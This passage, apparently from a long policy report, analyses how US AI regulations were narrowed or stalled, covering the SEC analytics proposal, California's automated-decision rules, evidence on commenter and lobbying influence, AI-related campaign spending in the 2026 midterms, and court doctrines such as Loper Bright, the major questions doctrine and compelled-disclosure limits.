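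Comments therefore probably help explain why the SEC did not finish the rule under Biden. Gensler's promise is good evidence that industry objections changed the agency's plans while Biden was still in office, but the court ruling also gave the SEC a reason to hesitate, so objections alone may not have stopped the rule. Comments do little to explain the withdrawal, because the new leadership after the inauguration would very likely have dropped the proposal regardless.

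### California's rules on automated decisions

California offers a cleaner test, because control of the state government did not change while its privacy agency was writing rules on automated decisions. Proposition 24, which voters passed in 2020, required the agency to regulate people's rights to learn about such decisions and to opt out of them. The agency published its formal proposal on November 22, 2024, and extended the comment period because of the Los Angeles wildfires. It published a narrower draft on May 9, 2025, and took comments on it until June 2. It adopted the rules on July 24, 2025, 244 days after the formal proposal.

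State law required the California Privacy Protection Agency to explain each change it made. Its explanations are in the *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, which is the source for the main cuts listed in the table.

| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Rules as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Tools that replace human decision-making or substantially facilitate it | Only tools whose output a business uses without human involvement |
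| Decisions covered | Lending, housing, education, jobs, healthcare, insurance, criminal justice, essential goods and services | Lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare |
| Profiling for behavioral advertising | Covered | Removed |
| Systematic observation of public places | Covered | Removed, but some profiling based on presence in sensitive places requires a risk assessment |
| Training of AI models | Wording on AI, deepfakes and generative models | Wording removed; a risk assessment depends on what the business intends |
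| Reports to the agency | Shortened versions of each risk assessment | Summary figures and a sworn statement; full reports on request |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Required | Removed |

The change to the definition of the technology probably matters most. An employer whose software rejects job applicants automatically still has to follow the rules. An employer can avoid them if a recruiter knows how to interpret the software's score, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to overrule it. The earlier draft could have covered both employers, because the software would have substantially helped the recruiter decide. The new test gives companies a reason to keep people involved in decisions, but it depends on the recruiter doing a real review, which is hard for an outsider to check.

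The agency estimated that the changes would cut the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules to businesses by about 83%, from $834 million to $143 million. Any rule costs businesses less when it covers fewer decisions, so this reduction does not prove that the first draft was unworkable. An estimate of savings to businesses also leaves out what consumers lose.

The California Privacy Protection Agency said it had narrowed the definition in response to comments asking it to follow other jurisdictions more closely. It explained many of the other cuts more vaguely, saying they would simplify implementation for businesses "at this time". Comments also led it to add some protection. Its list of sensitive places, such as healthcare facilities and food pantries, drew on comments about where tracking could reveal private information. It made no further substantive changes after the second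 round of comments.

Besides the public comments, the agency received feedback on the drafts from Governor Gavin Newsom, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. The governor and business groups may have asked for similar changes, in which case comparing drafts cannot show whose request the agency granted. A lack of legal power is a less likely reason for most of the cuts. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* points out that Proposition 24 gave the agency broad authority over automated decisions.

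The California Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, still opposed the narrower version. On the day the agency adopted the rules, it said they would cause "significant harm" to the state's economy (CalChamber (2025)). All five members of the agency's board voted for them anyway. The rules received final approval in September 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from January 1, 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The critics won large concessions but did not stop the rules, and the SEC might have reached a similar compromise if it had published the second version that Gensler promised.

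### Who succeeds in changing rules

Researchers have studied commenters' influence on many rules, mostly outside AI. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters had asked for with how the final rules differed from the proposals. Business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, but other commenters did not. Business influence was greater when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

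This result surprised many in the field because earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage. But it comes from fairly ordinary rules, and agencies may behave differently when politicians are paying attention. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Susan Yackee, 2006), a related study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, while attention from the president did not. Many AI rules attract an unusual amount of attention from Congress, so commenters may have less influence over them than over routine rules.

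In the largest study, *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (2024), Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues collected all 264,709 comments on 239 financial rulemakings by seven agencies under the Dodd-Frank Act. They matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organizations whose wealth they could measure, and compared those organizations with similar ones that had not commented.

Wealthier organizations were more likely to comment. Non-profits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, compared with $9 million for those that did not. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of non-profits outside banking. Size alone does not explain this difference. Among institutions with about $1 billion in assets, the researchers estimated that a commercial bank had a 29% chance of commenting and a non-profit savings association had a 12%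 chance.

The researchers measured a comment's success by counting the words in phrases of at least ten words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Ten more technical terms in a comment were associated with about one more matching word, and each additional legal citation with about 14 more. The most successful comment by this measure came from a law firm acting for the US Chamber of Commerce and others. The firm sent the SEC an edited copy of the agency's proposed rule, and the SEC adopted several of the edits. But one of the top five comments came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group, which persuaded the agency to close a loophole for bank employees.

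Carpenter and colleagues also tested why wealthier publicly traded companies were more successful. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things is explained by a third. Technical language in the comments accounted for a large share of the link, and legal citations for a smaller share. Campaign donations and spending on lobbyists accounted for little, and their estimated effects were not statistically significant. Non-profits with more volunteers were no more successful than others, which counts against the idea that wealthy groups win because they represent more people.

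The method has important limits. The researchers note that an agency and a commenter might both have copied a passage from a third source. They also counted matches in the preamble, where an agency explains its decisions, so a match does not always mean that the binding text changed. The method is also poorly suited to detecting deletions, which may add no words to the final rule. This is a serious problem for AI rules, because most of what business groups gained in California was deletions, and a search for copied phrases could have missed many of them.

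The evidence on financial rules is also mixed. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Steven Rashin, one of their co-authors, which examined thousands of comments on SEC rules and found no apparent link between an organization's resources and its success. They also cite a 2019 study by Ban and You, which found that the SEC was more likely to mention an organization by name in a final rule if the organization had more resources for lobbying.

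How often agencies cite a group's comments is a poor measure of its influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-funded groups, so they can defend the rule in court. Success also depends on more than wealth. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Maraam Dwidar's finding that agencies are especially likely to make changes that diverse coalitions ask for.

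### Comments on AI rules

Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 substantive comments in 40 federal dockets on AI, which included general requests for information as well as proposed rules. They counted the sources each comment cited and adjusted for its length. Civil society groups cited about 2.3 times as many sources as businesses, and universities about 2.4 times as many. Universities also cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which usually cited websites.

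The two studies measured expertise differently, so this does not necessarily conflict with the Dodd-Frank results, in which businesses seemed to succeed because of their expertise. A company can explain in detail how a rule would affect its software without citing any research. Trade associations also supply some expertise on companies' behalf. In the AI dockets, they cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, and legal arguments matter a great deal to an agency that expects a lawsuit.

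Tran and colleagues conclude that if AI companies used superior information to gain control of regulators, they probably would not do it through comments alone. That seems right, but the study did not examine whether the comments changed anything. It also left out dockets in which the government never responded, which would exclude many of the proposals that stalled. No large study appears to have measured commenters' influence on the final text of AI rules.

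The researchers also excluded 10,452 comments with little text, about 80% of them from individuals, and duplicate letters from mass campaigns. This was sensible for a study of evidence, but it makes the results a poor guide to public opinion. Agencies seem to make a similar distinction. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

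### Lobbying outside the docket

Companies can also lobby OIRA at the White House while it reviews a draft. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the text. Changes were more likely when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. The SEC's 2023 proposal did not need this review, but SEC rules now do, so companies have another chance to change them in a process with fewer public records.

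Interviews give some idea of what happens in private. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society, asking which methods of influence mattered most in American policy on general-purpose AI.

| Method | Interviews mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as by deciding which risks get attention | 15 |
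| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Using executives' social status or technical reputation | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Overwhelming officials with information | 1 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |

The methods at the top of the list work mostly before an agency publishes a proposal. For example, if companies persuade officials that regulation would cause the United States to lose a race with China, the officials may never draft a rule. Lists of withdrawn and stalled rules omit rules that were never drafted, so they may understate the influence of lobbying.

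Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, that is, bent it toward their own interests at the public's expense. Most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed the opposite possibility, that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors. Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), describing the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

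The interviews show what informed people believed in early 2024, before most of the AI proposals had failed. Wei and colleagues chose the experts partly through personal referrals and did not approach anyone then employed by a general-purpose AI developer. Excluding these employees probably made interviewees more willing to talk about industry influence, but also left out the people who know most about the companies' aims.

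Lobbying records are more objective but not very detailed. An analysis by Cheng and Tanglis, cited by Wei and colleagues, found that the number of federal lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. American disclosure reports list the issues and the government bodies that lobbyists contacted, but usually not what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it. A company's public position may not be a reliable guide either, since according to Wei and colleagues, many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

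AI industry lobbyists do not all want the same thing. Nvidia opposed limits on where it could sell chips, while some AI developers have supported safety rules that their competitors dislike. The industry's total lobbying spending therefore overstates the pressure on any single provision.

### Campaign spending in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors have also tried to influence who writes the rules. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. In August 2025 the firm joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and others in backing Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favored light regulation and started with more than $100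 million.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The contest was therefore partly between AI companies, although the opponents of strict regulation started with more money. Anthropic has since circulated its own draft AI bill in Congress.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups, which had more money, did poorly in the November elections and that the pro-safety groups did well. It also judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, which would have hurt any group that had backed many Republicans. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters rejected the industry's position on AI.

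The election results show that a large campaign fund could not guarantee a friendly Congress. But counting wins and losses misses other effects the money may have had. Groups often spend most in close races, and they will lose many of those even if their advertising helps. A member of Congress who never faced a hostile advertisement may still avoid sponsoring an AI bill for fear of attracting one. Researchers could test for this deterrent effect by comparing how members with safe and unsafe seats act on AI bills before and after such groups announce their plans.

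The Dodd-Frank study found that donations did little to explain who changed rules between the draft and final versions. This fits with the midterm results, but donations may have more effect on Congress, which decides whether an agency has the power to write a rule. Carpenter and colleagues make the same point about earlier stages of policymaking.

### Information or power

When an agency scales back a rule after companies complain, the companies may have told it something true that it did not know, such as that its definition of AI would include spreadsheets. Such a change can improve the rule. But the agency may instead have given way because the companies could sue, appeal to a governor or Congress, or damage an official's career, and the change may then weaken the rule for no good reason.

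Companies often give officials useful information while pressing their own interests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing at which witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed real expertise with points that served the company. The Dodd-Frank results are also consistent with both information and influence. Agencies may have responded to the quality of the comments, but wealthy companies could afford better ones. A company that submits a long comment full of legal citations informs the agency of problems with its rule and also warns that it is ready to go to court. Carpenter and colleagues cite work by Acs and Coglianese suggesting that businesses lobby partly to show their political strength.

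The changes an agency makes to a rule are one way to tell whether comments informed it or pressured it. If comments mainly provide information, the agency should repair the faulty provision and keep the rule's purpose. The SEC could have excluded spreadsheets and simple tables while still requiring firms to eliminate serious conflicts. If it had also accepted disclosure instead of elimination, pressure would have been a more likely explanation, because that disagreement was more about policy than drafting. Gensler's second version would have been very informative, but the SEC never published one.

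One of California's changes, aligning a definition with other jurisdictions, can solve a real problem for companies that operate in several of them. Dropping behavioral advertising and insurance looks more like a choice about whom to regulate, since the agency could have written a clear rule about either. The agency might reply that it was starting with the riskiest uses, and it did say it might revisit both definitions later, but that explanation will become less convincing if it never does.

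Researchers could also test whether agencies respond to the argument or to the person making it. They could find cases in which a university and a large company pointed out the same kind of flaw in different dockets, and compare how often agencies fixed it. Equal rates would support the view that comments influence rules through the information they provide. Researchers would have to match the rules carefully, because companies may choose to comment on the flaws that agencies are most willing to fix.

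How critics behave after a change is weaker evidence. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the rules after the agency cut their estimated first-year cost by 83%, so it evidently objected to more than the provisions the agency removed. But its earlier complaints could still have been correct, and lobbyists have little reason to praise a compromise while they might get a better one.

Dates can also help explain why an agency changed a rule, if the records are complete enough. A change made after a detailed comment but before any political intervention is more likely to reflect the information in the comment. In California, the agency received both comments and the governor's feedback before publishing its May 2025 draft, so the order of events reveals little about which led to the changes. Staff drafts from between February and May could show which changes the agency had decided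 to make before it heard from the governor.

The most direct test of critics' predictions will be possible from January 2027, when researchers can check what California businesses spend to comply with the automated-decision rules and whether the services that critics expected to suffer have suffered. If costs are far below the critics' forecasts, agencies should give such forecasts less weight in future. The provisions that California removed would remain untested unless another state adopts something similar.

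## Court rulings on what agencies may do

No court appears to have struck down the AI provisions of any federal rule described so far. But agencies write, narrow and drop rules with lawsuits in mind, so rulings about fishing boats, coal plants and tariffs affect what they will attempt with AI. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has made it easier to challenge an agency's claim of power, and lower courts have thrown out whole rules over procedural mistakes. Much of this law also restrains an administration that wants to repeal rules.

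### Who decides what a statute means

For forty years, judges settled many disputes about agency power in two steps. They first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they thought another was better. Lawyers called this Chevron deference, after a 1984 case about air pollution.

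The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over a rule that made fishing companies pay for observers on their boats. Six of the nine justices held that Chevron conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The majority said that every statute has a "single, best meaning", fixed when it was enacted, and that judges must find it themselves (Craig, 2025, *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*).

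Agencies keep some discretion under the new approach. A court may find that the best reading of a statute gives the agency a choice, and it then checks only that the agency stayed within the statute's limits and chose reasonably. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) lists the situations the majority named: Congress lets the agency define a term, tells it to fill in the details of a program, or uses a flexible word such as "appropriate". Judges may also give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive, especially if the view is long-held or draws on technical expertise.

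Most of the statutes behind AI rules are much older than the technology, but some of their terms still cover it. The 1991 law on "artificial" voices in phone calls fits AI-generated voices quite naturally. However, the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial judges need not follow the FCC's interpretation of that law, so the commission's declaration on AI voices is less secure than it was. The CFPB relied on a more contestable reading of a 1970 act to treat many data brokers as credit bureaus. The home-valuation rule is probably the safest of the three, because Congress expressly ordered it and left regulators some discretion.

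*Loper Bright* could also make some rules more durable. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could replace its predecessor's reasonable reading of a statute with a different reasonable one. Once a court has found the best reading, neither can depart from it. But the gain may be small. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* describes research by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack, who found that agencies rarely reversed interpretations that courts had upheld under *Chevron*.

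### How often agencies win

Studies of agencies' success in court give very different figures, mostly because they count different things. The usual baseline, *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), covers appeals-court decisions that cited *Chevron*. Two studies, one by Goodwin and Holm and one by Craig, cover lower-court decisions after *Loper Bright*. *Major Rules in the Courts* (Goodson and Szeto) tracks major rules, most of which have an economic effect of at least $100 million a year.

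| Study | What it counts | Agency success |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Walker | 1,558 agency interpretations, 2003–13 | 71% |
| Goodwin and Holm | 91 decisions in the 14 months after *Loper Bright* | 57% |
| Craig | 37 decisions on new rules in the first six months | 16% |
| Goodson and Szeto | Major rules challenged in court, 1996 to January 2021 | 49% |

Craig's figure is the most alarming but the least representative, because Craig counts temporary pauses as losses and several of the 37 decisions may concern the same rule. For example, courts repeatedly blocked one rule on gender identity in schools. Craig thinks many of these rules would have been vulnerable anyway. In the same six months, agencies won 71% of cases about orders, such as permits and penalties, which usually apply a statute in familiar ways. A rule on frontier AI would be much more like the new rules than the orders.

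In Goodwin and Holm's data, agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court decided that Congress had given them discretion, but only four of the 19 in which it found the statute unambiguous. The gap exists partly because judges who think an agency is plainly wrong tend to call the statute clear. Adding the word "appropriate" to an AI bill would probably help an agency in court, but would not necessarily raise its win rate to 89%.

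Random variation alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 71% to 57%, because the 95% range around the second figure is only about 47% to 67%. But the two samples contain different kinds of cases, and the result is consistent with both sides of the debate. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which favors limited government, argues in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that the drop is a correction, because Chevron had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers.

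Studies covering longer periods suggest that deference doctrine may have little effect on how often agencies win in court. Stiglitz (2026), in *Deference Realities*, used language models to classify about 500,000 published federal cases since 1875, and found that agencies did not consistently win more often when the official doctrine favored them, either after the 1930s or after Chevron. Orr, Trinh and Yin (2026), in *How Courts Reviewed FDA Action Before Chevron*, likewise found that Chevron did not change the Food and Drug Administration's success rate, although courts came to rely heavily on the decision in their reasoning. Stiglitz suggests that busy judges tend to defer in routine cases whatever the doctrine, and find ways to avoid applying it in the few cases they care about.

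The doctrine can still decide a particular case. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) describes a Labor Department rule that a trial court upheld under *Chevron* and an appeals court then struck down under *Loper Bright*. Judges would care about a case on a frontier-AI rule, so Stiglitz's averages give little reason to expect such a rule to survive.

Goodson and Szeto found that 78.7% of major rules went unchallenged in court. The rest had a 49% success rate, so courts failed to uphold at most about 11% of all major rules. But AI developers can easily afford to sue over a rule they dislike, so the risk for a frontier-AI rule is probably well above 11%.

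### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make highly consequential decisions, and a plausible reading of the statute may not be enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court ruled that this power did not extend to moving the whole country away from coal, reasoning that Congress would not ordinarily delegate such a decision in vague language. The Court used similar reasoning that year against a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people, and in 2023 against a plan to cancel $430 billion in student debt.

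In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how the major questions doctrine applies to a president's emergency powers. Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets presidents "regulate" imports during an emergency. The Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts stressed that no president had used it for tariffs in half a century, that Congress normally sets explicit limits when it delegates power over tariffs, and that the economic stakes were far larger than in earlier cases. He also rejected an exception for emergency laws, writing that "there is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine".

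Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of the opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but relied on ordinary interpretation. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes the justices as split into three camps.

The major questions doctrine may still have majority support despite the split. Gorsuch pointed out that the dissenters included justices who had joined earlier major questions decisions. Kavanaugh's dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined, proposed an exception for foreign affairs. A rule on American AI developers' domestic business would be hard to fit within that exception, so it could face six justices willing to demand clear authorization from Congress. A chip-export rule would have better prospects, because Roberts rejected the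 exception for tariffs but left open how it might apply to other foreign affairs powers.

The law firm Venable (2026) explains that courts have not settled whether the doctrine is a "clear statement" rule or one of several tools for finding a statute's best meaning. The difference could decide an AI case. Under a clear statement rule, an agency can lose even if it has the better reading of the statute, but if the doctrine is only one tool among several, a strong text can overcome it.

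The major questions doctrine has less force against the BIS proposal to require reports from frontier developers. The proposal would have burdened at most 15 companies, which is trivial compared with a vaccine mandate or student-debt cancellation. The more serious question was whether a power to study the defense industry covers tests of commercial software, which a court would decide by ordinary statutory interpretation under *Loper Bright*.

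The tariff ruling does little to weaken the legal basis for Commerce's proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers, although the checks rely on the same 1977 act as the tariffs. The Court said it was deciding only whether the act permits tariffs, not how far the power to "regulate" extends. The act also lets presidents "investigate" and "prohibit" transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest, and checking who is renting a computer is much closer to those powers than taxing imports is. The ruling came more than a year after Biden left office, so it cannot be why the proposal stalled.

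### The private-fund ruling and the SEC's AI proposal

On June 5, 2024, three weeks before *Loper Bright*, the Fifth Circuit narrowed the SEC's powers in *NA of Private Fund Managers v. SEC* (2024). Six trade associations had challenged SEC rules on advisers to hedge funds and other private funds, and the court struck the rules down. The SEC had relied on two sections of the Investment Advisers Act. The court held that Section 211(h), which Congress added in 2010, protects retail customers and does not cover private funds, whose investors are mostly institutions and wealthy people. Section 206(4) allows rules to prevent fraud, but the law firm Davis Polk (2024) reports that the court called the SEC's use of it "pretextual" because the agency had shown no "rational connection" between fraud and the rules.

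The SEC's proposal on predictive data analytics also relied on Section 211(h) for investment advisers, as Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC Private Fund Adviser Rules in Full* (2024) pointed out. The proposal defined investors to include people who invest in private funds, and the SEC would very likely have lost that part of the rule in the Fifth Circuit. Industry groups can often choose where to challenge an SEC rule, so the SEC had to take that court's position seriously even though other circuits might disagree.

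But the proposal was mainly concerned with software that steers ordinary customers, and the ruling left the SEC's authority over that largely intact. Section 211(h) expressly lets the SEC prohibit or restrict conflicts of interest, as the proposal tried to do. For brokers, the SEC relied on a parallel section of another act and covered only individual investors. It could have removed private funds from the AI rule and kept most of the rest.

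The timing also limits how much the ruling can explain. When the court ruled, the SEC had gone 239 days since comments closed without publishing a new version, and 229 days remained before the inauguration. The ruling gave the agency a good reason to redraft one part of the proposal and perhaps to worry about the others, but it did not make the whole proposal unlawful.

### Unanswered comments and missing analysis

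An agency with clear power can still lose in court because of how it made a rule. In *Ohio v. EPA*, decided the day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court paused a plan to cut ozone pollution that drifted across state lines. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, using estimates of which pollution controls were cost-effective for the group. Other lawsuits then removed about half the states from the plan. Commenters had warned that this might happen and asked whether the same limits would still make sense for the remaining states. Five justices thought the EPA had probably failed to give a reasonable answer. The four dissenters argued that the comments had not raised the point clearly and that the EPA's method did not depend on the number of states.

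The ruling was provisional, but it gives commenters an obvious tactic. They can identify an assumption behind a rule, ask what happens if it proves wrong, and sue if the agency does not respond. Rules on frontier AI rest on many such assumptions. For example, a rule that applies above 10^26 training operations makes sense only if models trained with more computing power tend to be more dangerous. A company could ask whether the threshold would still be justified if more efficient training methods produced equally capable models below it. An agency could give a good answer, such as a promise to review the threshold every year, but it would need time to write one, and BIS had very little left when it proposed its reporting rule.

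The Eighth Circuit struck down the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) popular "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have made subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start, because the agency had not published a required preliminary analysis. The FTC Act requires this analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives for any rule with an annual effect above $100 million. The FTC had expected a smaller effect, and did not publish the analysis even after an administrative law judge found that costs would exceed that threshold. According to Keller and Heckman's *Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule*, the agency argued in court that the rule did not reach the threshold and that any error was harmless.

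The Eighth Circuit disagreed and struck down the entire rule on July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply. The judges said they did not endorse deceptive subscriptions but found the procedural failures "fatal", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025). Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Negative Option Rule for Procedural Violations* (2025) explains that the omission denied the public a chance to comment on alternatives and the agency's estimates.

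The FTC could easily have avoided this loss by publishing the analysis and taking another round of comments, though this would have delayed the rule somewhat. An agency writing an AI rule often cannot say with confidence whether the rule's costs will exceed $100 million, so it would be wise to prepare the analysis anyway. A late start can also defeat a rule this way, because an agency with only two months left must risk a mistake that it could have repaired with a year to spare.

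### The same law applied to repeal

The leading case on arbitrary rulemaking concerned a repeal. In 1981 the Reagan administration's road-safety agency dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. It reasoned that manufacturers would mostly install belts that drivers could detach, so the requirement would save few lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine justices found the repeal arbitrary because the agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags alone. They held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its decision satisfactorily, whether it is adopting or rescinding a rule.

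A court applying *State Farm* to ONC's removal of model cards for predictive health software would ask why ONC did not keep a shorter card for the hospital staff who choose and check the software. If ONC gave a reasoned answer, a challenger would probably lose, since judges may not substitute their own policy for the agency's.

This law appears to have had real effects. In Goodson and Szeto's data, courts upheld 63.0% of the Clinton administration's challenged major rules but only 32.1% of the first Trump administration's, which implies that about two thirds of the latter did not survive intact. The Trump figure covers all challenged major rules, not only repeals, though many of that administration's most contested rules were deregulatory.

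The first Trump administration won in 45.4% of court opinions and the Biden administration in 45.5%, which suggests that judges were not uniquely hard on deregulation. Counted by rule instead of by opinion, Biden's rate was 40.5% as of early 2025, when many of the lawsuits were still unresolved. Opponents of both presidents chose sympathetic courts, and challenges became more common over the period. Major rules have become harder to defend in court under either party.

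The protection against repeal also has large gaps. An agency that withdraws a proposal removes no existing legal duty, so a challenger has little to sue over. Courts usually decline to review decisions not to enforce a rule, following *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), although a blanket refusal is easier to challenge than a decision about one company. Export rules are exempt from most of this review. *State Farm* therefore gives the most protection to rules that an agency finished through the ordinary process, which helps explain why the model cards outlasted the SEC's proposal by more than a year.

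### Limits on compelled disclosure

Disclosure requirements are one of the mildest forms of AI regulation, but companies have challenged them under the First Amendment, which limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. The Institute for Law & AI describes three standards courts use to judge such requirements. Strict scrutiny, the default for laws that dictate the content of speech, requires the government to have a compelling reason and to use narrowly tailored means. Intermediate scrutiny, which often applies to commercial speech, is less demanding. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, and allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service.

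Elon Musk's company xAI sued over California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation that includes a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, concluding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

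California's victory was qualified, since Bernal wrote that xAI still had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed. Commentators disagree about which test he applied. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* says he applied the lenient *Zauderer* standard, while the Institute for Law & AI says he examined the law more closely than courts usually examine disclosure rules. The standard was still disputed on appeal, where a brief supporting the law in *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) urged the Ninth Circuit to adopt *Zauderer*.

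Two earlier Ninth Circuit rulings suggest that AI disclosure requirements are most at risk when they push companies to express opinions on contested subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children. Those assessments were kept out of public view, so confidentiality alone does not protect a requirement from being blocked.

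How much computing power a developer used and whether someone stole its model weights are matters of fact. So are the contents of a training-data summary, which may be why California's law requiring one has survived so far. A requirement to publish an assessment of whether a model could cause a catastrophe is more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the answer depends on predictions and on what the developer considers an acceptable risk. Legislators could reduce that vulnerability by requiring companies to report which tests they ran and the results. But the public would then not learn a company's judgment about its own model, which is often what people most want to know.

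xAI also invoked the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes property, including some trade secrets. Mondaq considers this argument stronger for systems that a company released before the law existed, because the company could not have expected to reveal how it built them. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds that xAI sued in April to stop Colorado's AI Act too. Companies therefore have constitutional arguments that work against a statute as well as a rule, and no amount of clear authorization from Congress answers them.

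### The end of most regulators' independence

Commissions such as the FTC, the FCC and the SEC have traditionally had some independence from the president. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect them from such removal. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that an agency uses that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies.

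The Court decided only the FTC's case, and it upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal in a separate ruling the same day. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor's dissent named the FCC and the SEC among the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset.

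The ruling mainly affects how quickly a commission can change course on AI rules. A new president no longer has to wait for commissioners to resign or for their terms to expire. This makes a commission's rule less durable, but it also helps a president who wants one, because a reluctant majority can no longer block it for long. The practical loss for AI regulation so far is modest, because the SEC had withdrawn its AI proposal and the FCC had left both of its own unfinished before the Court ruled.

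The ruling matters more for any new AI regulator Congress might create. Legislators probably cannot protect its leaders from dismissal, but the Congressional Research Service suggests they could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote. Such rules would make sudden reversals less likely but would also make it harder for the agency to act, as the FEC's record on deepfakes illustrates.

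### A hypothetical license to release a frontier model

Suppose an agency required companies to get a government license, granted after a review of safety tests, before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. "Release" would mean publishing the weights or letting customers use the model over the internet. Congress has not passed a law that provides for such a license, so the agency would have to find the power in an existing statute.

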